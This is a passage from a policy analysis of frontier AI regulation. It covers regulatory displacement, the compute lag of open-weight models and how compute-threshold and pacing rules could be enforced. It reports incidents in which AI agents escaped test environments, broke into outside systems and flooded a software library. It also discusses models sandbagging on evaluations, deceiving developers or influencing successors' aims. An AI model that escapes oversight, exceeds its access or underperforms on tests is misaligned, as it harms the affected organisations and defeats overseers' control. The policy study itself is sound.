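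AI disclosure laws have some of these advantages. They give officials experience and create work for auditors, who would profit from stricter rules. But writing a safety framework doesn't make safe AI much cheaper to build, and auditors are unlikely to become as influential as the companies they audit. Research on policy sequences also tends to focus on policies that grew, which can make growth seem more common than it is. Colorado's law, for example, became weaker after a strong start.

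American frontier AI laws have become stricter since SB 53. New York shortened the reporting deadline, Illinois made audits compulsory, and the FRONTIER Act would add minimum standards and a power to suspend development. The state laws made that bill easier for its sponsors to write, and the prospect of more state laws gives companies a reason to accept a federal one. But earlier versions of the California and New York bills had included audits, which legislators removed before the bills became law. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were therefore reviving an older idea as much as they were extending a weak law.

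New evidence of danger may also explain the change better than the earlier laws do. Bullock dates a remarkable shift in the American debate to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026. When sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quoted a Republican supporter who pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Congress might have considered strict rules after these events even if no state had acted, but the state laws provided tested wording that it could use.

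## Whether rules push development abroad or into military programmes

Companies that oppose an AI law often warn that development will move elsewhere. Abiri reports that OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that regulatory arbitrage (moving an activity to a jurisdiction with lighter rules) would send AI development to places with little oversight. Such a warning could mean that a company will move its headquarters, train its models in another country, or keep a product out of a strict market. The company might also stay where it is and lose customers to a foreign rival, or continue the work for an army that civilian rules don't cover. Each claim needs its own evidence because one can be true without the others. For instance, a headquarters can move to Texas while the engineers and chips stay where they were.

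### Moving a headquarters

Companies have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Days later he said it had no plans to leave, and in 2025 OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice. Abiri also cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British startup network, in which 43 percent of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. But Britain has no law on frontier AI, and the problems reported in the survey were shortages of investment and skilled staff.

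A law can still prompt companies to move. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and X would leave California for Texas, and blamed a state law about schools and pupils' gender identity. Complying with that law would have cost his companies nothing, so the move is better evidence of his politics than of the effect of regulatory costs. California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters there.

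Companies would gain little by moving, because New York's and the EU's laws also bind companies that serve those markets from elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. When countries' rules differ, a company can move somewhere with lighter rules, but it has to follow several sets of rules if it sells abroad.

Abiri cites Anu Bradford's argument that Europe's shortage of frontier developers is due far less to strict regulation than to other causes, including fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. The AI Act can't explain much of Europe's lag, since American companies were well ahead before it existed.

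### Moving a training run

Frontier training has become harder to move abroad as it has become more expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives estimates of $50,000 to train GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. It also cites a prediction of about $1 billion for frontier models trained in 2024 and $10 billion for the next generation. Only a few companies and governments could pay $10 billion for a training run, and they would need a place with enough chips and electricity for it.

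Most such places are in the United States. According to Abiri, American AI companies also attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China, although these figures leave out much of what the Chinese state spends. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, put the biggest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion for 2026. A company that wanted to escape an American limit on training would have to leave such buildings behind and rent or build replacements abroad, and it might also need an American export licence for the chips.

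AI companies can easily move development from one US state to another. xAI trains models in Memphis, Tennessee, and OpenAI's best-known new site is in Abilene, Texas. Both companies chose these places for their land and power before California's law took effect. A California rule that applied only to training inside the state would therefore miss much of what Californian companies do.

A British court case shows how a rule tied to the place of training can fail. Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, for training an image generator on its photographs. During the 2025 trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Nothing suggests that Stability trained abroad to avoid British copyright law, but the location still kept the court from ruling on the training.

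Staff can move more easily than data centres. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. They say that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American companies are foreign-born. Many of these people could leave if an American law ended their work, though most other countries have far less computing power. The available figures show where researchers studied and where they work now, but not whether any moved because of an AI rule.

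### Keeping a product out of Europe

There are several clear cases of companies withholding AI products from the EU:

- Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023. It postponed the European launch until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked how the product protected privacy.
- Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. European iPhones got them in spring 2025, about five months after American ones.
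- Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its new models for images and text in the EU, and complained that European regulation was unpredictable. Its dispute with regulators mainly concerned the use of Europeans' data for training. When it published Llama 3.2 that September, the licence excluded companies based in the EU from using those models.

In each case the company objected to a privacy or competition law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply, so these cases are weak evidence about the effects of safety-testing rules. The companies also had an interest in blaming regulators, and Apple was introducing its features gradually by language and country anyway.

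Withholding a product is also weak evidence that development has moved. Meta had already trained the models it withheld from Europe, and people elsewhere could download them. If those models had been dangerous, withholding them from Europe would hardly have made Europeans safer. It would also have weakened any Brussels Effect.

### What compliance costs

Whether a company leaves depends partly on the cost of staying. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites an estimate that the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, as well as the figure mentioned earlier of up to 17 percent of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces that percentage to a 2021 study, published three years before the Act became law. In that study, it was the worst case, for a company that was not already doing any of the required work.

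Both figures come mainly from debates about high-risk uses such as hiring software. A cost that burdens a small company may be trivial for a frontier developer. For example, €400,000 is about 1 percent of the estimated cost of GPT-4's training run and less than 0.05 percent of the cost of a $1 billion run.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) predicted that complying with the strictest draft then under discussion would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a general-purpose model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. The Future Society, a policy group, used this estimate to argue for stricter duties, so it had a reason to prefer a low number. But the estimate fits with the overlap between the EU's code of practice and companies' existing safety frameworks. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from Oxford University,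 found that for most of the safety and security measures in a draft of the code, at least five companies' documents contained relevant passages. A company that already does what a rule requires pays little extra to comply, though a passage in a policy document doesn't prove that the company follows it.

All of these figures are predictions or comparisons of documents, and none measures what a developer spent on compliance. They also leave out delay, which may cost much more. Suppose a developer invests $1 billion in a model that would earn $200 million a month while it is the best on the market. Compliance at 1.34 percent of the investment would cost $13.4 million. A compulsory review that delayed the release by two months would cost $400 million in lost earnings, about 30 times as much. Present laws mostly impose compliance costs, whereas a licence or a pacing rule would impose the cost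 of delay.

Companies can also escape a rule without relocating, so a study that counted only relocations would miss some of the rule's effect. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that the cost of the AI Act gives companies a reason to avoid as much of it as they can, while still obeying its wording because fines run up to 7 percent of worldwide revenue. It calls the result "avoision", conduct in the grey area between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. A developer might stop training just short of the 10^25 operations at which the EU's heavier duties begin.

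### How far behind the followers are

A company that stays and complies with the rules may still lose its lead. The best public evidence on how quickly that could happen comes from comparing closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

Three organisations have measured the gap. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined one model from the Chinese company Z.ai in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* gives a more recent estimate for hacking.

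| What was compared | Who measured it | When | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General capability of GLM-5.2 | CAISI | July 2026 | 6 months |
| Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | CAISI | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking ability | AISI | Summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
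| Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it only matched a model almost seven months older. One of these attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warns that its results cover only hacking ability.

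The true gap may be wider than the general figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers can't prepare for. CAISI's results support this. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On CAISI's private test of translating programs into other programming languages, they scored 42 and 78 percent. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on the private test, although Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability lay between those of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

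Followers also use much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. It scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than xAI's Grok 4, which came out six and a half months earlier and took about 86 times as much computation, by an estimate that Epoch AI calls speculative. Kimi K2.5 is far below the computation threshold in California's and New York's laws, so a Chinese company could sell such a model to Californians without any of the duties that apply to xAI, and would not have to relocate to do so.

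### What a short lag means

People who fear that Chinese companies will overtake American ones and people who want American companies to slow down can both cite a four-month Chinese lag. If American companies paused for six months, Chinese companies that could advance at full speed on their own would end the pause two months ahead, but those that mostly copied American models might still be behind.

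The size of the lag doesn't show whether Chinese companies are copying the closed models or doing independent research with fewer chips, because either could leave them four months behind. The lag's stability is slightly more informative. Epoch AI measured a lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, although the closed models had improved greatly in between. Copying would explain why Chinese companies kept up without passing the closed models. Independent research would also explain it if they learned to use their chips better at about the rate that American companies bought new ones.

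A better test would be how followers fare when the leader's newest model is hard to access. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, which made it harder to distil. AISI cautioned that its findings did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos's large jump in hacking ability. In October, Epoch AI found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking, towards the upper end of AISI's earlier range. This is consistent with followers depending on access to the leader's models. However, the two organisations used different tests, and a sudden jump by the leader would widen the gap for a while even if nobody was copying. Repeating the comparison over the next year would give stronger evidence.

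### Losing customers

In June 2026 a sudden US restriction on an American AI company gave foreign competitors a selling point. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, because it might be possible to get around their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Within four days Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 and was advertising it as available across borders. A Japanese company promised customers frontier performance without the risk of export controls. The US government later reversed its decision on one of the two models.

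Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order taught foreign customers not to depend on American AI. They also point to OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026.

This shift in use is large, but most of it probably had nothing to do with safety rules. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, and the rise began before any American frontier law was in force. Price is a more obvious explanation. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a model from DeepSeek. Z.ai must also have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, so the order gave Z.ai a sales argument but didn't cause it to build the model. Graylin and Rosenwasser themselves conclude that the United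 States should regulate AI at home, but they object to export controls that can cut off customers overnight.

A rule can also favour open-weight models by not covering them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says the White House's voluntary review covers certain closed frontier models but reportedly no open ones so far. If Congress made such a review compulsory and still left out open models, a company could avoid a long wait by publishing its model's weights. Users who wanted the newest model without delay would also have a reason to choose an open one.

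### The rules China places on its own developers

China also regulates its AI developers, although American opponents of regulation often assume that those developers face no comparable burden. Any generative AI service for the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and be on file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it launches. The agency can fine or suspend a provider, and the provider is responsible for what its model produces. Abiri cites figures showing that eleven companies had completed the process by September 2023, and 346 services had done so by March 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the total at more than 700 models by the end of that year.

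Chinese companies have grown quickly under these rules. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue doubled every year from 2022 and reached $105 million in 2025. Investors valued the company at $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 and at about $65 billion by July. So an AI industry can still grow under compulsory review before release, though nobody knows how fast Z.ai would have grown without it.

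The comparison with regulation meant to prevent existential risks is weak, because the Chinese rules apply when a company offers a service to the public. A developer can train a model of any size and use it internally without an assessment. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. Regulation therefore places a real burden on Chinese companies but provides little of the safety that supporters of American rules want.

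Graylin and Rosenwasser cite China's chip policy as further evidence of restraint. When Washington allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, although it was better than the Chinese chips they could get. They conclude that China is not sprinting towards artificial general intelligence. Beijing may instead expect a long race and accept slower progress now to build its own chip industry. An American official who believed China was not sprinting would have less to fear from a pause than one who believed it was preparing for a long race.

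### What the military exemptions cover

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company does the work. If a company builds a system for an army and later sells it to the police or a hospital, that use falls under the Act because the system no longer serves only the exempt purposes. The exemption refers to AI systems, not the general-purpose models they are built on, so a developer that sells its model to the public still has to test it even if armies are among the customers.

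New York's law binds only nongovernmental developers and does not distinguish between models by purpose. It might therefore cover a contractor that trained a model only for the army, although the contractor could argue in court that a state has no power over federal defence work.

Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, notes that the US federal government has separate rules for defence and national security, with different frameworks for different agencies. Such rules tend to govern how soldiers and officials use AI. For example, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required that people be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but it did not limit how capable a model the Pentagon could train.

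Cheverton, a former British defence official, argues that these exemptions are less complete than they look. She describes three ways in which civilian rules could still affect armed forces:

1. They could change what the market offers. A rule on general-purpose models would affect the military tools that companies build on them. An antitrust case that broke up a supplier, or a privacy law that restricted training data, could do the same.
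2. Courts could interpret civilian laws in ways that limit what security agencies may do. Armed forces in combat answer to the law of armed conflict, but a domestic counterterrorism programme or a contract dispute could come under ordinary law.
3. They could add hidden costs or risks. Suppliers would pass on the cost of complying, and a public register of models could help an enemy work out what a military system relies on.

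These effects are possible, but Cheverton gives no measured example of a civilian AI rule that weakened a military. PrimerAI, which sells AI software to defence customers, sponsored her paper. Even so, her first mechanism would reduce the risk of accidents, because an army that buys its models from the companies that serve the public gets models those companies have already tested and protected from theft. This benefit is limited, since the army can retrain a model after delivery and use it in ways the company never tested.

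### Whether civilian rules encourage a state programme

Tabarrok expects governments to restrain companies while building dangerous systems of their own. This would be displacement only if the rules on companies made a state programme more attractive than it already was, which depends on the kind of rule.

Suppose a defence ministry can license a frontier model for $5 billion a year or spend $50 billion to build one. If a disclosure law raises the developer's costs by 1.34 percent and the developer passes on the full increase, the licence costs another $67 million a year, and the ministry would still license the model. If the law instead forbids companies to build any model above a certain capability but exempts the state, the ministry can't license such a model and must build one or do without. The cap on companies then gives the ministry a much stronger reason to build its own if it thinks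 a rival is building one.

If the rules exempt AI built for military purposes, as the EU's do, a company that had reached the civilian limit could carry on under a defence contract with the same engineers and chips. Outsiders would then know less about the work, and the state would have a stake in continuing it. The main obstacle might be staff, since secret work usually requires citizenship and many engineers at American companies come from abroad.

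No government has yet moved AI development into a government programme to avoid limits on companies, because none has capped what companies may build. Governments' actions so far suggest that rivalry matters more than regulation. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. At the time, the United States had no binding limits on frontier companies for such a programme to avoid. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the Energy Department's laboratories and data to build AI for science, while his administration was trying to remove state AI laws.

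A government might also plan civilian regulation and a state AI programme together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes both domestic rules and a US-led partnership between companies and allied governments to develop frontier AI. If a country adopted both, that would not show that the rules had pushed development into the state programme.

### Which claims have evidence behind them

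| Kind of displacement | Evidence so far | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters move | Threats and surveys, but no known move by a frontier developer because of an AI safety law | Company registrations before and after a law, compared with those in similar states |
| Training moves | Training already happens far from head offices, for the sake of power and land | The location of each large run, and the sites the company considered |
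| Companies withhold products | Documented in the EU, mostly for months and because of privacy or competition law | Launch dates by country, with the legal duty that caused each delay |
| Customers switch to foreign models | Documented on one service, but price may explain it | Customers' reasons for switching, and changes just after a new rule |
| Followers overtake a restrained leader | Only asserted, since no leader has paused for long enough | Followers' progress while the leader withholds or delays its models |
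| Armed forces take over the work | Only asserted | Military training runs and contracts before and after a limit on companies |

The lack of departures suggests that disclosure laws don't drive developers away. It is much weaker evidence about a strict limit, because a company that won't leave California to avoid writing a safety framework might leave to avoid a year's delay. The most useful evidence in the near future may come from Illinois, where compulsory audits begin in 2027 while most other states require none. If developers stopped offering their models in Illinois or delayed releasing them, the audits would be the likely reason.

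The last row of the table would be the hardest to fill in because no public list covers armed forces the way New York's register will cover companies that train large models. A civilian limit could therefore appear to work, with every registered company obeying it, while the most dangerous training continued unreported in military programmes.

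## Whether preventive rules can be enforced

To stop a company from training a forbidden model, a government has to learn of the training run, establish that it breaks a rule, order the company to stop, and enforce the order. No government has taken all four steps, since none has capped what companies may train. The evidence on enforcement comes from how regulators handled accidents in 2026, from proposals for stricter rules, and from developers that interrupted their own training.

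Suppose the United States required a licence for any training run above 10^26 operations. The regulator denies one company a licence, but the company secretly starts a run of 2 × 10^26 operations anyway. The run takes 77 days on the 30,000 chips from the earlier example, so the government has 77 days to complete all four steps.

### Learning of the run

Existing laws rely mostly on companies' own reports, and a company that deliberately breaks a licensing law won't report it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November open letter in which European policy groups complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much compute a developer uses.

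Self-reporting can also fail when nobody sets out to break the law. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said both companies had reported incidents under the AI Act, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

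OpenAI may not have reported two other incidents to the EU. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by the research group LawAI, OpenAI did not report one in May 2026, in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages. It has not said whether it reported the other, a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks this may be partly because it is unclear what the law requires.

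Employees could be a better source, because a run on 30,000 chips would be hard to hide from the engineers who keep the chips working. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to check how a company uses its compute, if the penalties for cheating were harsh. The EU has opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

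A government can also look for large data centres from outside. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that the government track where US chips are sold, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing in countries that don't cooperate. Sales records and power consumption would reveal a site with 30,000 chips, but they wouldn't show what the chips were doing. This part of Koonin's argument, that training a language model resembles other heavy computing from outside, holds even for very large runs.

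It is easier to tell from inside a data centre whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. The AI Futures Project recommends giving auditors the access of a privileged employee, so they could read the company's records and watch its systems. Network taps, which measure the data passing between chips, could also help, because chips training one model together have to exchange results constantly, while chips answering separate customers' questions can work in small groups. IFP wants government and industry to build and test such tools, and to build one data centre in which outsiders could verify everything. The AI Futures Project would start a domestic rule without waiting for these tools.

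The most likely failure at this step is that the government knows about the data centre but believes a false account of what happens there. In the example, the company could describe its 77 days of training as service to customers. An auditor who read only the company's summary would have no reason to doubt it.

### Establishing that the run breaks the rule

Suppose an engineer reports the run in its third week. Inspectors then have to show that the run needs a licence. They estimate its compute by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the number of seconds. If the company claims that its chips are idle half the time, the estimate for the whole run falls from 2 × 10^26 operations to 10^26, exactly the limit. Even with no idle time, the total is below the limit for the first 39 days, so inspectors also need the company's plans to show how much compute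 the full run will use.

Preventive rules are most likely to fail because an argument about definitions lasts longer than the run in question. The incidents of 2026 started several such arguments in Europe. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Some lawyers cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) think it doesn't, because the Act exempts research. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

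LawAI explains that the Act's duties apply most clearly to models that a company has put on the EU market. The model mainly responsible for the July incident was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. A second OpenAI model also took part, and the company released it publicly on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI considers this second model the more natural basis for a duty to report. If only internal models had taken part, OpenAI might have had no clear duty to report.

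Another difficulty is that the Act's definition of a serious incident may not cover a purely digital break-in. The definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment, and lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects. Legislators wrote it for finished applications, before they added duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts.

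California's law has similar gaps. LawAI points out that three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require physical harm. If a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California unless somebody was injured or killed. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, is reportable only if the developer judges that the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. State officials are now preparing amendments under an executive order. LawAI wants the amendments to name events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself.

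A limit on training could benefit from the same approach. Inspectors can prove that a company used 30,000 chips for 77 days more easily than they can prove that the resulting model will be dangerous. But a rule based on the number of operations works only while that number remains a fair guide to danger.

### How algorithmic progress erodes a compute threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, though with wide uncertainty. If that continues, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take, after t months,

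10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

The table applies the formula to a run that lasts a little under six weeks.

| Months from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 30,000 |
| 24 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3,750 |
| 32 | 6.25 × 10^24 | 1,900 |
| 48 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 470 |

This makes a violation easier to hide and harder to define. At this rate, in 32 months a run the size of Koonin's supposed weather forecast, about one-sixteenth of the American threshold, would produce a model as capable as one trained at the threshold today. Koonin therefore overstates how hard it is to detect the largest current runs, but his argument will soon apply to runs that produce equally capable models.

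If the compute needed to reach a given capability kept halving every eight months, a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden's order set that threshold, would need about 4 × 10^24 in December 2026. Some followers have improved much faster. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 six and a half months later with an estimated 1/86 of the compute, and the eight-month trend accounts for less than a factor of two of that reduction. The rest must come from distillation, an inefficient training run at xAI, or an error in the compute estimate, which is speculative.

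LawAI expects models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations to surpass today's best models soon. It also says that people outside OpenAI can't tell from public data whether the internal model behind the July incident exceeded California's threshold. LawAI proposes requiring any developer that has trained one frontier model to report incidents involving all its models, including smaller and unreleased ones. This rule would cover existing frontier developers, but not a new company that trained a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold.

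A regulator could instead keep lowering the threshold. The EU can designate smaller models as dangerous, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. A falling threshold would cover the same capability for longer, but it would also cover more companies each year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch every site with 470 chips, rather than a few sites with 30,000.

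### The AI Futures Project's four limits

The AI Futures Project's proposals for pacing AI development would regulate how a company uses all its computers, or how much danger it creates, so they depend less on the size of any one training run. The group would begin with a simple pause if necessary, then move to limits that are better but harder to apply. It recommends adopting either compute shares or the age limit, not both, except that a minimum share of compute for transparent safety research could accompany the age limit.

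| Limit | Example number | What an auditor checks | How a company might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | 100% of working compute serves outside customers | That none of it goes to training or experiments | Prepare training data for use after the pause |
| Compute shares | At least 70% serves outside customers and 25% goes to transparent safety research | That the customers are genuine and the safety work is public | Have a customer generate training data and send it back |
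| Age limit on models used for AI research | Training finished at least nine months ago | Which models helped with which research | Describe AI research as something else |
| Risk limit | 1% existential risk a month | How likely the company's plans are to cause a disaster | Put pressure on the assessors |

External inference is the group's term for running finished models to answer outside customers' requests. The compute shares leave 5 percent for making models more capable. A company with 100,000 chips could use 5,000 of them for this, so the run in the example would take 15 months instead of 11 weeks. If the company used 30,000 chips anyway, an auditor could prove the breach without counting operations or predicting what the model could do.

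But a company with 600,000 chips could give the run its 30,000 chips and still obey the rule. The shares slow every company in proportion to what it owns, but they don't limit the size of a model. The group therefore proposes that the government measure the capabilities of unreleased models and adjust the shares if progress is too fast. A company might train its models to do badly on those measurements, but the group thinks auditors could detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability.

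Auditors would also have to check that work for customers wasn't used for training. The group wants companies to promise not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders, and not to train on customers' data or on records of their models' work for customers. Otherwise a friendly company could rent the model, use it to produce thousands of worked solutions, and sell them back as training material.

The 25 percent for safety research poses a different problem, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. The group proposes that auditors check that a company publishes the work, which is easier than judging its purpose. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay for all the computing and give its rivals the results. However, a company might keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less informative about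 its real models.

The group would start this share at about 5 percent, low enough that companies could do little harm by misusing all of it, and raise it once the arrangement worked. Even then, the group assumes that safety research would speed up capability research as much as another 5 percent of compute would. So an auditor could find that every share complied with the rules while companies put about twice the intended effort into making models more capable.

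Under the age limit, a model must be nine months old before it can do AI research. The public is therefore likely to use it before the developer's researchers do, which gives outsiders time to notice its faults. The rule also delays when a very capable model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Auditors would have to decide which activities count as AI research. For example, an engineer might ask a new model to speed up a program that serves customers, and the same program might also speed up training. Exemptions for testing and safety work would be useful, but each one would give companies another way to label restricted research as exempt.

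Under the risk limit, several outside organisations would examine each company and estimate the chance that its plans for the coming period would end in catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and forbid plans above the limit. The group prefers this method, if regulators can make it work, because it rewards companies for reducing danger. For example, a company that caught a model trying to influence its successor's aims could lower its estimated risk by withdrawing the model, but would get no credit for doing so under a rule on compute.

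The total risk allowed by a limit of 1 percent a month depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the total would be about 42 percent, close to the 40 percent in the group's example. But the group supposes the period would last 18 months at full speed. If pacing stretched it to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, each company's risk would have to average about 0.6 percent a month.

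The group itself calls the limit, a 1 percent risk each month, enormously high. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The group's limit is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the disaster would be far worse than a plane crash.

Nobody could check the risk estimates against experience in time to correct them. If assessors put a company's risk at 1 percent a month and the true figure was 5 percent, the company would have a 54 percent chance of getting through a year without catastrophe. The AI Futures Project notes that an existing outside review of developers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes no such numerical estimates. It also warns that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder under a rule based on a fixed share of compute.

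IFP would apply any pacing more narrowly. It wants officials to specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous and to act only if companies did that research. Companies would then shift staff and compute from it to safety work or to new uses of existing models. This avoids slowing companies down before there is a reason to. However, the government would have to detect the dangerous research inside a company's own offices, and it would have less time to act once it did.

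### Ordering the company to stop

Even if inspectors in the example have proof by day 50, an official still needs the legal power to end the run, and most existing rules don't provide it.

| Rule | Strongest measure | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Restriction of a model in the EU; a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not clearly, if the company hasn't put the model on the EU market |
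| California SB 53 | A fine of up to $1 million for each violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations | No |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce | Yes, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| White House Accord | None | No |

The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. By 9 October it had sent its first requests for information, which covered model security, external testing and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, including how many there were and whether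 they affected Europe.

KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the companies answered on 24 November and that the Commission had imposed no penalty. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying that several American states are also investigating.

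In the 16 weeks between 2 August and the companies' answers, a developer could have completed the run in the example and started another. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Commission was examining past incidents under new powers and had no known emergency to stop. The delay may also reflect the size of its staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 officials were working on AI safety. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, they can call on a panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can request information and formally warn the Commission of a serious risk. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

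The American government has acted faster without a law written for the purpose. In June 2026 it effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, describes this as licensing in all but name and wants clear rules to replace it. The measures are some evidence that developers obey sudden instructions from Washington, but they affected who could use finished models and didn't require anyone to stop training.

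The FRONTIER Act's emergency order could also suspend a model's development or internal use, as Crowell & Moring explains. In the example, the company would reply that a half-trained model in a closed data centre presents no imminent risk. The government could prove that the company had no licence but fail to prove such a risk, so a licensing law would need its own power to stop an unlicensed run without proof of danger.

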